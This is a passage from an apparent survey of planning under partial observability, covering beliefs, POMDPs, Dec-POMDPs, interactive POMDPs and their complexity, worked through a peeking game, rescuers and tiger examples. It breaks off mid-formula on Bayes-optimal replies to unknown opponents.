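In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström set out how a single player can replace its history with a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik then showed how to compute optimal play exactly when a finite number of steps remain, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the first explicit model to Drake. He also says that Striebel proved, at about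 the same time as Åström's work, that these probabilities are all the player needs in a wide class of control problems.

Monahan also illustrates the model with a frog. In an MDP, the frog jumps between lily pads and always knows which pad it is on. In a POMDP, the one-player case of a POSG, fog covers the pond, and the frog can try to find out where it is before it jumps. The peeking game becomes a POMDP once we fix player 2's policy. Here player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between rock and scissors, and player 1 knows this.

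### Updating a belief

A belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). When a player with belief b takes action a and observes o, it must update b to account for both.

As before, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after taking action a. Let O(o | s′, a) be the probability of observing o after taking action a and arriving in s′. If the observation function is deterministic, this probability is always 0 or 1.

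Before seeing o, the player carries its belief through the transition. It arrives in s′ with probability Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where the sum is over the old states s. This serves as the prior in Bayes' rule, which gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator, the probability of observing o at all, is the numerator added up over every s′.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the update with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The player starts in one of those three with equal probability. When it tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If it tries to step east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for cells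 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Cell 4 becomes more likely because a player in cell 2 after the first step would probably have reached the goal on the second.

In the peeking game the item does not change, so updating the belief takes only Bayes' rule. Each reading of "rock" multiplies the odds on rock by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of "scissors" divides them by 4. From even odds, one reading of "rock" raises the probability of rock to 0.8, and two raise it to 16/17, or about 0.94.

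### Why the belief is enough

The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Ignoring the rest of the history loses no information about the state, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, by the definition of an MDP, and the observation depends only on the new state and the action. The action itself gives no extra evidence about the current state, because the player chose it using only what it had already seen.

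The expected return of any plan for the rest of the game is the sum, over states s, of b(s) times the plan's expected return from s. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same expected return, so the same plan is best after both. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. In the peeking game, "rock" then "scissors" and "scissors" then "rock" both lead back to a probability of 1/2, so player 1 can forget which came first.

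The player needs the whole list of probabilities. Suppose player 1 gives rock probability 0.6 and scissors probability 0.4. If player 1 acted as if rock were certain, they would show paper and earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Showing rock would earn 0.4 on average.

The argument also requires a single player. Garrido-Merchán notes that the belief suffices because nobody else is conditioning on anything. With an active opponent, the next state also depends on the opponent's action, which depends on a history that player 1 cannot see. Probabilities for the state of the game do not include that history. The coin-tossing player 2 causes no problem because it acts once, with known probabilities.

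### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Let Vₙ(b) be the highest expected return the player can get with belief b and n steps left, with V₀(b) = 0. Then

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(b′) ].

R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. The first sum, over states, is the immediate reward the player expects. The second, over observations, adds up the value of the belief b′ that each observation would produce, weighted by the observation's probability. This is a Bellman equation, and the player can solve it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

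The formula resembles Shapley's, but since there is no opponent, a maximum replaces the value of a table. The belief replaces the state, and because the player always knows its own belief, the hidden-state problem becomes a fully observed MDP. But even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the player cannot earn rewards just by believing it is in a good state, because the update computes its belief from a correct model. If the belief gives a state probability 0.3, the player is in that state 30% of the time it holds that belief, so the reward averaged over the belief is the reward it will receive on average.

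### What a peek is worth

In the peeking game against the coin-tosser, let b be player 1's probability that the item is rock. As in the game without peeks, showing rock earns 1 − b on average and showing paper earns 2b − 1, so player 1 should show rock if b is below 2/3 and paper if it is above.

Leave out the cost of peeking for now. With no peek, player 1 shows rock and earns 0.5, as before.

With one peek, the two readings are equally likely. After "rock", b is 0.8 and playing paper has an expected payoff of 0.6. After "scissors", b is 0.2 and playing rock has an expected payoff of 0.8. The average is 0.7.

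With two peeks, both readings are rock with probability 0.34, both are scissors with probability 0.34, and they disagree with probability 0.32. Player 1 earns 15/17 by playing paper in the first case, 16/17 by playing rock in the second, and 1/2 by playing rock in the third. The average is 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.78.

A player who knew the item would always win, and earn 1.

The value of information is how much more a player can expect to earn with it than without it. One peek is worth 0.2 here, and full knowledge is worth 0.5. Two peeks are worth 0.28, so the second adds 0.08 on average, but the gain differs greatly between the two readings.

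Suppose the first reading is "rock". If player 1 doesn't peek again, player 1 shows paper and earns 0.6 on average. If player 1 does peek again, the second reading is "rock" with probability 0.68, and player 1 still shows paper, earning 15/17 on average. With probability 0.32 the second reading is "scissors", b falls to 1/2, and player 1 switches to rock, earning 1/2 on average. The second peek therefore raises the average to 0.68 × 15/17 + 0.32 × 1/2 = 0.76, a gain of 0.16.

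Now suppose the first reading is "scissors", so player 1 would show rock and earn 0.8. A second "scissors" lowers b to 1/17, which makes rock an even better choice. A reading of "rock" brings b back to 1/2, where player 1 still shows rock. The second peek cannot change the action, so it is worth nothing.

Each peek costs 0.1. Here are the four plans worth comparing.

| Plan | Earns before costs | Average cost | Earns after costs |
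|---|---|---|---|
| Show rock at once | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always peek once | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Always peek twice | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Peek once, and again only after "rock" | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Before deductions for peeking, the best plan earns as much as always peeking twice, but half the time it avoids the second deduction. Player 1 can earn at most 0.6 by fixing the number of peeks in advance, so the decision to peek again should depend on what player 1 has seen.

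### One line for each plan

The calculation so far starts from b = 1/2. What if player 2 uses a biased coin, and player 1 knows the bias?

If the item is rock, player 1 wins under the best plan in the table only when both readings are "rock", with probability 0.64, and draws otherwise. The peeks reduce the return by 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 on average, so the plan earns 0.46. If the item is scissors, it earns 0.80. With belief b that the item is rock, the plan's expected return is 0.46b + 0.80(1 − b), a straight line in b. Every plan has a line like this, because its expected return is an average over states weighted by the belief. With more than two states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

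For each belief, the player picks the plan whose line is highest there, so Vₙ is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines. There are finitely many plans for a finite number of steps, so the edge consists of finitely many straight pieces. Because it is the highest of several straight lines, it is also convex, meaning that it bends only upwards. Smallwood and Sondik proved both properties and gave an algorithm that uses them to compute the best policy. Åström had already devoted *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* to the convexity.

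With two peeks available, the upper edge in the peeking game has five pieces.

| Probability of rock | Best plan | Earns if rock | Earns if scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | Show rock | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 to 0.56 | Peek. Show rock after "scissors", peek again after "rock" | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.56 to 0.74 | Peek once, then show what beats the reading | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 to 0.87 | Peek. Show paper after "rock", peek again after "scissors" | 0.84 | 0.10 |
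| 0.87 to 1 | Show paper | 1 | −1 |

(After a second peek, player 1 shows what beats the second reading.)

Player 1 never needs 142 of the 147 plans, and an algorithm can avoid listing most of them. With one peek left there are 12 plans, and only three of them are ever best: show rock, show paper, or peek and show what beats the reading. With two peeks left, player 1 only needs to continue with one of these three after peeking, so there are 3 + 3 × 3 = 12 candidates to compare instead of 147. Bernstein and colleagues describe the general method, which builds longer plans out of the surviving shorter ones, then uses linear programming to discard any that are not needed at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm tries to find the useful plans directly. It looks for a belief at which changing one part of a known plan would improve on everything found so far, and stops when there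 is no such belief.

The convexity of the value function is another reason why free information cannot hurt a lone player. A peek moves the belief b from 1/2 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and these average to 1/2. By convexity, the average of the values at 0.8 and 0.2 is at least the value at 1/2. The same holds for any observation, since the possible new beliefs always average to the old one, so peeking can lower the player's expected payoff only because of its price.

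The table also shows that valuing peeks one at a time can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose player 2 hides rock with probability 0.32. One reading of "rock" raises this probability to 0.65, still below 2/3, so a single peek cannot change what player 1 shows and is worth nothing on its own. Yet the best plan, which is to peek and then peek again after "rock", earns 0.691, compared with 0.68 for showing rock at once. The Bellman equation gives the right plan because its value for the first peek takes into account everything player 1 could do afterwards, including peeking again.

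In longer problems the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Monahan doubted that exact calculation over long horizons was practical, since the pieces could soon exceed the memory of any computer of the time. If the game has no fixed end and later rewards count for less, the value is still convex, but Kaelbling and colleagues warn that it may have infinitely many pieces. Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) gave an algorithm for this case, using a class of policies whose cost functions are made of straight pieces. Later work proved that exact solutions cannot be computed in general.

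### Acting to learn

Engineers had faced the same trade-off. The Soviet control theorist Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). His controller steers a machine whose behaviour is not fully known, so it must both push the machine towards the goal and test how it responds. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) calls these directive actions and trial actions. If the machine changes, old information about it becomes outdated, and in *On optimal control of Markov processes* (1962) Feldbaum found that the best controller stores new information and lets obsolete information decay.

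The Bellman equation over beliefs needs no extra term for the value of information. An action can add value through the first sum, as reward, or through the second, by leading to beliefs that allow better choices. Peeking contributes −0.1 to the first sum but makes up for it in the second. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, since most do both. A robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

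*Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) separates controllers that learn by accident from controllers that plan to learn. The first kind updates its estimates after every measurement but chooses each action as if no more measurements were coming. In the peeking game, such a player would count the penalty for peeking but not the benefit of the information. It would show rock at once and earn 0.5, while a player that plans to learn earns 0.63.

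The two kinds of controller do equally well when the state moves linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. Tse explains that the controller's actions then have no effect on how accurately it can estimate the state, so there is no reason to probe. The best controller can act as if its estimate were the truth, a property called certainty equivalence. This property depends on the measurements as well as the dynamics. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that if the measurement noise varies with the state, a controller can learn more by moving to where the noise is lower. The paper also recalls Witsenhausen's example, in which two controllers have different information that they cannot share. Linear rules are then no longer the best, even though the problem is otherwise linear, Gaussian and quadratic.

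An action can also destroy information. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the player opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, so what the player has learned about its position becomes useless. With two steps left, the best first action is to listen, whatever the player believes. If the player opened a door first, it would not know where the tiger was at the last step, and its best action then would be to listen, for a reward of −1.

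Over an unlimited number of steps, with discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more reports of the tiger than the other. One report from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85, and opening the right door would still lose 6.5 on average. A lead of two reports raises the probability to 0.97, and opening then earns about 6.7. The player can follow this policy by counting reports, without calculating a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the player needs a lead of five.

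The best policy can be more complicated. Monahan describes a machine that may be working or broken, where the owner can leave it alone, inspect it perfectly, or replace it. Ross proved that the best action can change up to three times as the probability of a fault rises: leave it alone, inspect it, leave it alone again, replace it. In a related problem about when to stop and collect a reward, Monahan found that with imperfect tests the best action could alternate between waiting and testing several times before stopping became best.

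Monahan distinguishes POMDPs, where the player knows every probability in the model and is unsure only of the current state, from problems in which the model itself is unknown. Feldbaum's controllers face the second kind, which *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates with what machine learning researchers call Bayesian reinforcement learning. The same mathematics covers both, because the unknown quantity can be treated as part of the hidden state, as Harsanyi's types were. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) does this for a controller that must learn one unknown number, and derives a Bellman equation over a two-dimensional belief. Each input has an immediate cost and also affects how much the next measurement reveals about the unknown number. In the peeking game, the unknown could be the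 bias of player 2's coin. Player 1 has little chance to learn it in a single play, but over repeated plays each peek would reveal something about the opponent as well as the item.

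## 2002 to 2005: the model is defined and proves hard

A lone player can replace its history with a belief because no other player is acting on a remembered history. Around 2000, many of the problems that planning researchers cared about involved several players, such as robots in a football team, controllers of a power grid or computers sharing a network, each acting on its own remembered observations. Between 2002 and 2005, researchers gave these problems a common definition, found an exact method for small ones, and proved that no method can solve all of them quickly.

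### The 2004 definition

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defined the Dec-POMDP, in which several players with different observations earn the same reward. In 2004 Bernstein, Eric Hansen and colleagues extended the model by giving each player its own reward.

Their POSG has a set I of players, a set S of states and a starting distribution b₀. Each player i has its own actions Aᵢ, observations Oᵢ and reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). One table covers everything that happens by chance:

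P(s′, o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ).

This is the probability that the game moves to s′ and the players receive these observations, given the old state and everybody's actions.

The 2004 version is broader than the two-player tuple in the first section. It allows any number of players, and because the rewards need not sum to zero, players can have partly shared interests. It also keeps noise in the observations instead of including it in the state, so correlated observations need no special treatment. Players receive no observation before their first action, and the horizon (the number of steps) is fixed.

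Any finite game that fits the definition can also be written as one of Kuhn's trees, but the definition gives a much shorter description. If the peeking game allowed 20 peeks, the tuple would need only 89 states, while player 1 would have more than two million information sets in the tree.

### Why a belief about the state is not enough

When a second player also acts, a plan's expected return from each state depends on what that player has seen, so the plan can't be valued by averaging a single return per state over the belief.

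The two rescuers from the first section are a good example. Their signals are correct with probability 0.8, and they score 10 together at the victim's door and −10 together at the other. Call the doors, which are equally likely to hide the victim, red and blue. If both follow their signals, they are both correct with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split up with probability 0.32. If splitting up costs c points, the average score is

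0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32c = 6 − 0.32c.

| What the rescuers do | Splitting costs 2 | Splitting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| Both always take the red door | 0 | 0 |
| Both go against their signals | −6.64 | −12.4 |
| Share signals, then choose together | 6 | 6 |

Following the signals stops being worthwhile when c passes 18.75. The last row is not available to the pair, since they cannot talk. Compared with that row, they lose 0.64 points when c is 2 and 6 points when c is 20 because their signals are private.

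Suppose c is 20 and one rescuer's signal points to the blue door, so the rescuer believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is there. If the partner always takes the red door, choosing red scores −6 on average and choosing blue scores −20. If the partner follows its own signal, choosing red scores −13.6 on average and choosing blue scores −0.4. The better door changes from red to blue even though the rescuer's belief about the victim stays the same.

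Shapley's recursion and the Bellman equation both split a game into smaller games that begin at a known state or belief. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) attributes the difficulty of POSGs to the lack of a state or belief known to all players at which to split the game, because they act at the same time without seeing the state or sharing their observations.

### A belief that includes the other player's plan

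Bernstein and colleagues treated the other player's plan as another hidden variable. A plan for the remaining steps is a policy tree, the kind of tree counted earlier. Player 1's belief assigns a probability to each pair (s, q′), where s is the state and q′ is the tree player 2 will follow from now on. Player 1 doesn't need to know which history led player 2 to q′, because q′ specifies player 2's action after every future sequence of observations.

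If player 1 follows tree q, its return from such a pair is again a single number:

v(s, q, q′) = R(s, a, a′) + Σ P(s′, o, o′ | s, a, a′) v(s′, q(o), q′(o′)).

Here a and a′ are the actions at the roots of the two trees, and q(o) is the subtree of q that follows observation o. The sum runs over next states and both players' observations. The value vector of q consists of v(s, q, q′) for all pairs (s, q′). Expected return is linear in the larger belief, so the graph of each tree's return is a straight line or plane, as it was for each plan in the one-player case.

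The dynamic programme works backwards from the last step. In each round it does the following.

1. Build every tree that is one step deeper and whose branches end in trees kept from the previous round. Do this for each player.
2. Compute the value vectors of the new trees.
3. Pick a player and discard any tree that is not needed, meaning that at every belief some other tree does at least as well. A linear program can test this.
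4. Repeat step 3 for each player in turn until no player has a tree to discard.

Step 4 must be repeated because discarding one player's tree shrinks the other's set of possible beliefs. Suppose that in the contest without peeks, player 2 can also hide a steel plate, which loses a point to rock or paper but wins two points against scissors. The plate is player 2's best choice against a player who shows scissors. But rock is still a better choice than scissors for player 1, whatever player 2 has hidden, so player 1 discards scissors. Hiding rock is now at least as good for player 2 as hiding the plate against anything player 1 might still show, so player 2 can discard the plate.

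In the peeking game, player 2 has nothing left to do after hiding the item, so this procedure prunes player 1's plans as in the one-player case, from 147 to five. The final round adds player 2's choice of what to hide. Neither of player 2's plans can be pruned, because hiding rock is better against a player who shows rock at once and hiding scissors is better against one who shows paper at once. That leaves a table with five rows and two columns. The algorithm does not choose among the remaining plans, so finding an equilibrium still requires another method, such as linear programming.

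### What the algorithm removes

A strategy is strictly dominated if some mixture of the player's other strategies does better against everything the other players might do. It is very weakly dominated if some such mixture does at least as well against everything. Bernstein and colleagues proved that their algorithm repeatedly eliminates very weakly dominated strategies from the game's normal form without writing it down.

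Suppose the algorithm discards a small tree q. By linear programming duality, some mixture of the remaining trees does at least as well as q in every state and against every remaining plan of the other players. If a complete plan contains q, the player can instead draw a tree from this mixture whenever play reaches q. The resulting behavioural strategy does at least as well as the original plan. Because the player has perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem turns this strategy into a mixture of complete plans, so the original plan is very weakly dominated. Discarding q therefore removes every complete plan that contains it, and all of these plans are very weakly dominated.

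In a zero-sum game, the eliminations leave the value unchanged, because the player always has a replacement that is at least as good. In a cooperative game, at least one optimal combination of plans survives, so the algorithm solves finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs exactly. In other games, eliminating a tied plan can hurt the other player. Suppose player 1 gets the same reward for turning left or right, but player 2 gets 10 points only if player 1 turns left. Each of player 1's plans very weakly dominates the other, so the algorithm may discard "left", and player 2 would then lose the 10 points.

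Discarding only strictly dominated trees would not fix this, because a bad tree can belong to a plan that never uses it. In the peeking game, consider the plan "show rock at once, but if I had peeked, I would show scissors". Player 1 never reaches the second part, so the plan earns as much as any other that shows rock at once, and it is not strictly dominated. An algorithm that discarded "show scissors" for being strictly worse than "show rock" would also discard this plan. Game theorists call such a part of a plan an incredible threat. In 2004 it was an open question whether a dynamic programme could remove only the strictly or weakly dominated strategies.

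Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cooperative problem in which two nodes share a broadcast channel. Each node can store one message. If exactly one node sends, its message gets through and the pair scores 1, but if both send, the messages collide. After a node sends its message, its store refills at each step with probability 0.9 for the first node and 0.1 for the second. Both nodes get a noisy signal of whether a message got through. The problem has 5 states, and each node has 2 actions and 2 observations.

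With a horizon of 4, each node has 32,768 trees. Each tree's value vector has 5 × 32,768 entries, so listing all the vectors would take more than five billion numbers for each node. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a brute-force version without pruning ran out of memory after 3 steps. The dynamic programme completed 4 steps, with about 1% as many policies as brute force would have produced.

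If both stores start full, the best pair of trees scores 3.89 on average, out of a possible 4. A fixed schedule in which the first node sends, then the second, then the first twice more gets the same score. Its chances of success at the four steps are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.9, which add up to 3.89. The test therefore shows how much pruning saves, but on a problem where the nodes can do just as well by ignoring their observations.

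The algorithm also examines only one player's trees at a time, which can be a weakness. In the rescue example, if the penalty for splitting up is 20 and one rescuer always goes against its signal, the other does best to go against its own signal too. The algorithm must therefore keep this plan for both rescuers, even though they score −12.4 when both follow it. Bernstein and colleagues suggested, as future work, looking for pairs of plans that are worse for everybody and removing them together.

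### Beliefs about beliefs

The dynamic programme plans for all the players from outside the game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead took the point of view of one player. They noted that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium gives a player no guidance if the others are not following it. In their model, the interactive POMDP, the player predicts what the others will do and chooses a best response.

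The hidden state of an interactive POMDP consists of the state of the game and a model of player 2. A model describes what player 2 has observed, how it receives observations, and the rule it uses to turn them into actions. The simplest rules, such as choosing each action with a fixed probability, ignore history. More elaborate models give player 2 beliefs and rewards and assume it acts optimally. Those beliefs can be about player 1 as well as the state, so player 1 may hold beliefs about what player 2 believes about player 1, and so on.

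When player 1 updates its belief, it has to consider what player 2 probably did, because player 2's action also changes the state, and what player 2 probably saw, because that changes player 2's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two players facing the tiger's doors from the last section. Each player collects its own rewards, and if either opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random one. Each player also hears creaks that suggest, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has opened a door.

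Suppose both players start with even odds on the tiger's location and listen, and player 1 hears the tiger on the left. Player 1 now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Player 2 hears equally well, so player 1 believes with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 that player 2 also heard it on the left.

If they both listen again, player 2 will have heard the tiger twice on the same side with probability 0.745. A lone player's best policy is to open a door at that point. If player 2 does so, what player 1 has learned about the tiger's position is no longer useful. A player who treats player 2 as constant random noise would not anticipate this, because they would expect a door to be equally likely to open at any time.

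An infinite hierarchy of beliefs is not computable in general, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a finite level. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the state and treats the other player's actions as noise, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 player has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other player, and a player at level l considers models up to level l − 1. With at most M models at each level, planning takes about as much work as solving Mˡ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. At any finite level the belief is still a sufficient statistic, and for a finite horizon the value function is still piecewise linear and convex.

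A level 2 player may mispredict an opponent at level 2 or higher, since none of its models can represent one. Adding levels does not remove this limit, because a player that could model every opponent would have to model opponents that are modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such a player to the halting problem. Player 1's plan also depends on the models and probabilities it starts with. If the true opponent resembles none of those models, more observations will not correct the mistake.

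### Why planning for partners is hard

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, PSPACE those it can solve with polynomial memory, and EXP those it can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take longer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

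Bernstein, Givan and colleagues asked whether the players in a Dec-POMDP have policies whose expected total reward reaches a given threshold. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more players if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Under the same limit on the horizon, it is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. P differs from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If EXP also differs from NEXP, as most theorists believe, the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case. The problem is at least as hard when longer horizons are allowed, but the proof that it belongs to NEXP does not cover them.

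That proof is short. A policy lists an action for every observation history, and when the horizon is less than the number of states, the list is at most exponentially long. A computer can then go through every sequence of observations and add up the expected reward in exponential time.

The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard uses a tiling puzzle. Given a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and the side length of a square board, the task is to decide whether the whole board can be tiled. A side length of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the board has a trillion squares.

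The puzzle becomes a Dec-POMDP in which two players each receive the position of a random square, one binary digit at a time, and then name a tile for that square. They lose points if they saw the same square and name different tiles, or saw neighbouring squares and name tiles that may not touch. Neither player knows which square the other saw, so they can avoid all penalties only if they agree on a complete and correct tiling in advance. A single player who saw both squares could cheat by choosing any two tiles that fit.

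The game's state stores only one digit from each of the two squares, because storing both squares in full would require an exponential number of states. The players must later repeat all the digits. They don't know which digits were stored, so lying about any of them risks a penalty.

The problem stays NEXP-complete when the players' observations together reveal the state exactly, so noise is not what makes it hard. The difficulty does depend on memory. *Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, considers players who can react only to their latest observation. Deciding whether they can all expect a positive reward is NP-complete for two or more players, as was already known for one player.

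With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP, the one-player case, whether some policy reaches a given value, with or without discounting. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, note that the same is true of infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs and zero-sum POSGs. With discounting, a planner can still get as close as it likes to the best value by planning for enough steps and ignoring the rest, because later rewards add very little.

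Researchers have therefore looked for good answers to particular problems. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) replaces a cooperative game with a series of smaller games that look only a little way ahead and use a rule of thumb to value everything after that. Other methods search among joint policies from the viewpoint of a planner who picks every player's policy in advance. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) speeds up this kind of search by letting the players remember only recent observations, grouped into clusters. It also calculates an upper limit on how good the best policy could be, by assuming that the players learn the true state every so often.

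### Why one opponent may be easier than a partner

Goldsmith and Mundhenk also studied games between two teams. They asked whether the first team has fixed, non-random policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. If each team has at least two members and the horizon is no longer than the game's description, this question is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP procedure can solve if it also gets immediate answers to questions in NP. The procedure guesses the first team's policies and uses the answers to check whether the second team can defeat them.

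The proof of hardness uses the tile puzzle again, and it requires two players on each team for the same reason as before. Allen (2015) thought it odd for a team to fail because its opponents are willing to ruin themselves. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, he required success only against opponents who can also expect a positive reward, and he got the same complexity for teams of any size, including one. This result does not settle the original question for two individual players, which Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open.

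If the two players may randomise, the linear program of the 1990s gives an upper limit on the problem's complexity. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that this program solves a zero-sum game in polynomial time if the game is already written as a tree. For a horizon no longer than the game's description, the tree is at most exponentially large, so we can write it out and solve it in exponential time. The zero-sum problem is therefore in EXP, while planning for two partners is NEXP-complete. The zero-sum problem is also at least as hard as solving a POMDP, the special case where the opponent has only one action.

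Planning against an opponent in a zero-sum game is easier than planning with a partner. We can replace the opponent's problem with its dual, which turns the search for an equilibrium into one linear program. This method does not apply to partners, because both are trying to increase the same payoff, which depends on the product of their probabilities. Partners can also get stuck on a plan that neither can improve alone. If the rescuers lose 20 by splitting up, then following signals, always taking the red door and going against signals are each a best response to a partner who does the same, but only one of the three is the best plan for the pair.

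Limiting memory makes some competitive problems easier. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) considers games with long-run average payoffs in which each player has a limited number of memory states. Finding a near-optimal strategy against equally limited opponents is then in the class FNP^NP, well below the exponential classes. But approximating the value is NP-hard even for a single player with no memory.

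In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report that, to their knowledge, the exact complexity is still open when an opponent acts in every round. They show that when the opponent acts only once, by secretly choosing one of n starting states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like an ordinary POMDP. The player may have to randomise in this case, but never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies.

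The peeking game is a problem of this kind with n = 2, because player 2's only decision is which item to hide. Player 1 can therefore play optimally by mixing two of its five remaining plans. With probability 10/27, it peeks, and peeks again only if the first reading is "rock". With probability 17/27, it peeks exactly once and shows whatever beats the reading. Player 2 hides rock with probability 5/9. Player 1 then earns about 0.61 per game on average, compared with 0.33 when it cannot peek.

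## 1999 to 2015: the best reply to an opponent one does not know

Player 1's equilibrium policy in the peeking game earns about 0.61 whatever player 2 hides. If player 2 always hides rock, player 1 could earn 1 by showing paper at once. To do better than the equilibrium policy, player 1 must know or learn something about the opponent and use it without becoming easy to exploit. Between the late 1990s and 2015, researchers worked out how to do this, mostly with poker as the test case.

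### A known opponent becomes part of the environment

Suppose player 1 knows player 2's policy π′ exactly, and π′ never changes. When player 2 has history h′, it takes action a′ with probability π′(a′ | h′). For player 1 this is just one more chance event, so it can go into the transition probabilities. The hidden state becomes the pair (s, h′), and the new transitions are

P̄((s₁, h′₁) | (s, h′), a) = π′(a′ | h′) × P(s₁ | s, a, a′),

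where h′₁ is h′ followed by the action a′ and player 2's observation of s₁. Rewards that depend only on the state carry over unchanged. If they depended on both actions, we would average them over a′. Player 2 has now disappeared as a decision-maker, and player 1 faces a POMDP, which it can solve with the belief update and Bellman equation of the 1960s and 1970s.

The history h′ has to be in the state because player 2's next action may depend on it.

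Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis did this in *Best-response play in partially observable card games* (2005) for a poker game with eight cards, numbered 1 to 8. A dealer and a gambler each have two coins, put one in the pot and get one card. The gambler can bet its other coin, and the dealer then folds or calls. If the gambler doesn't bet, the dealer can, and the gambler folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

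The gambler can face only 16 decision situations, holding one of eight cards either before or after the dealer bets. Each situation gives the gambler exactly one belief about the dealer's card. The POMDP therefore reduces to a small MDP whose states are these beliefs, which ordinary dynamic programming can solve.

Oliehoek and colleagues computed an equilibrium, in which the dealer wins 0.0625 coins per game on average. They then fixed the dealer's equilibrium policy and solved the gambler's POMDP, and did the same with the roles reversed. Both best replies earned exactly the equilibrium payoff, as they had to, because no policy can do better than the value of the game against an equilibrium policy. The result is therefore a check on the method. A deterministic policy is always enough for a best reply, but it remains the best reply only while the opponent keeps to its policy.

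The reduction allows an opponent whose behaviour changes, provided it changes by a known rule. Player 1 can treat a series of games as one long game and include player 2's memory of the earlier games in h′. Garrido-Merchán warns about a different case, in which several players learn at once and each wrongly treats the others as a fixed environment.

### An opponent drawn from a prior

Usually player 1 doesn't know π′ and has only an opponent prior, which assigns a probability w(π′) to each policy player 2 might be using.

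After observing history hₜ, player 1 revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

w(π′ | hₜ) ∝ w(π′) × Σ μ(s₀) ∏ π′(a′ₖ | h′ₖ) P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ, a′ₖ).

The product runs over the steps so far. The sum runs over every sequence of states and opponent actions that would have shown player 1 exactly what it saw. Player 1 doesn't see player 2's actions or observations, so it has to add up all the ways π′ could have led to hₜ. Player 1's own action probabilities would multiply every policy's total by the same factor, so they cancel.

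A Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises

Σ w(π′) J(π, π′),

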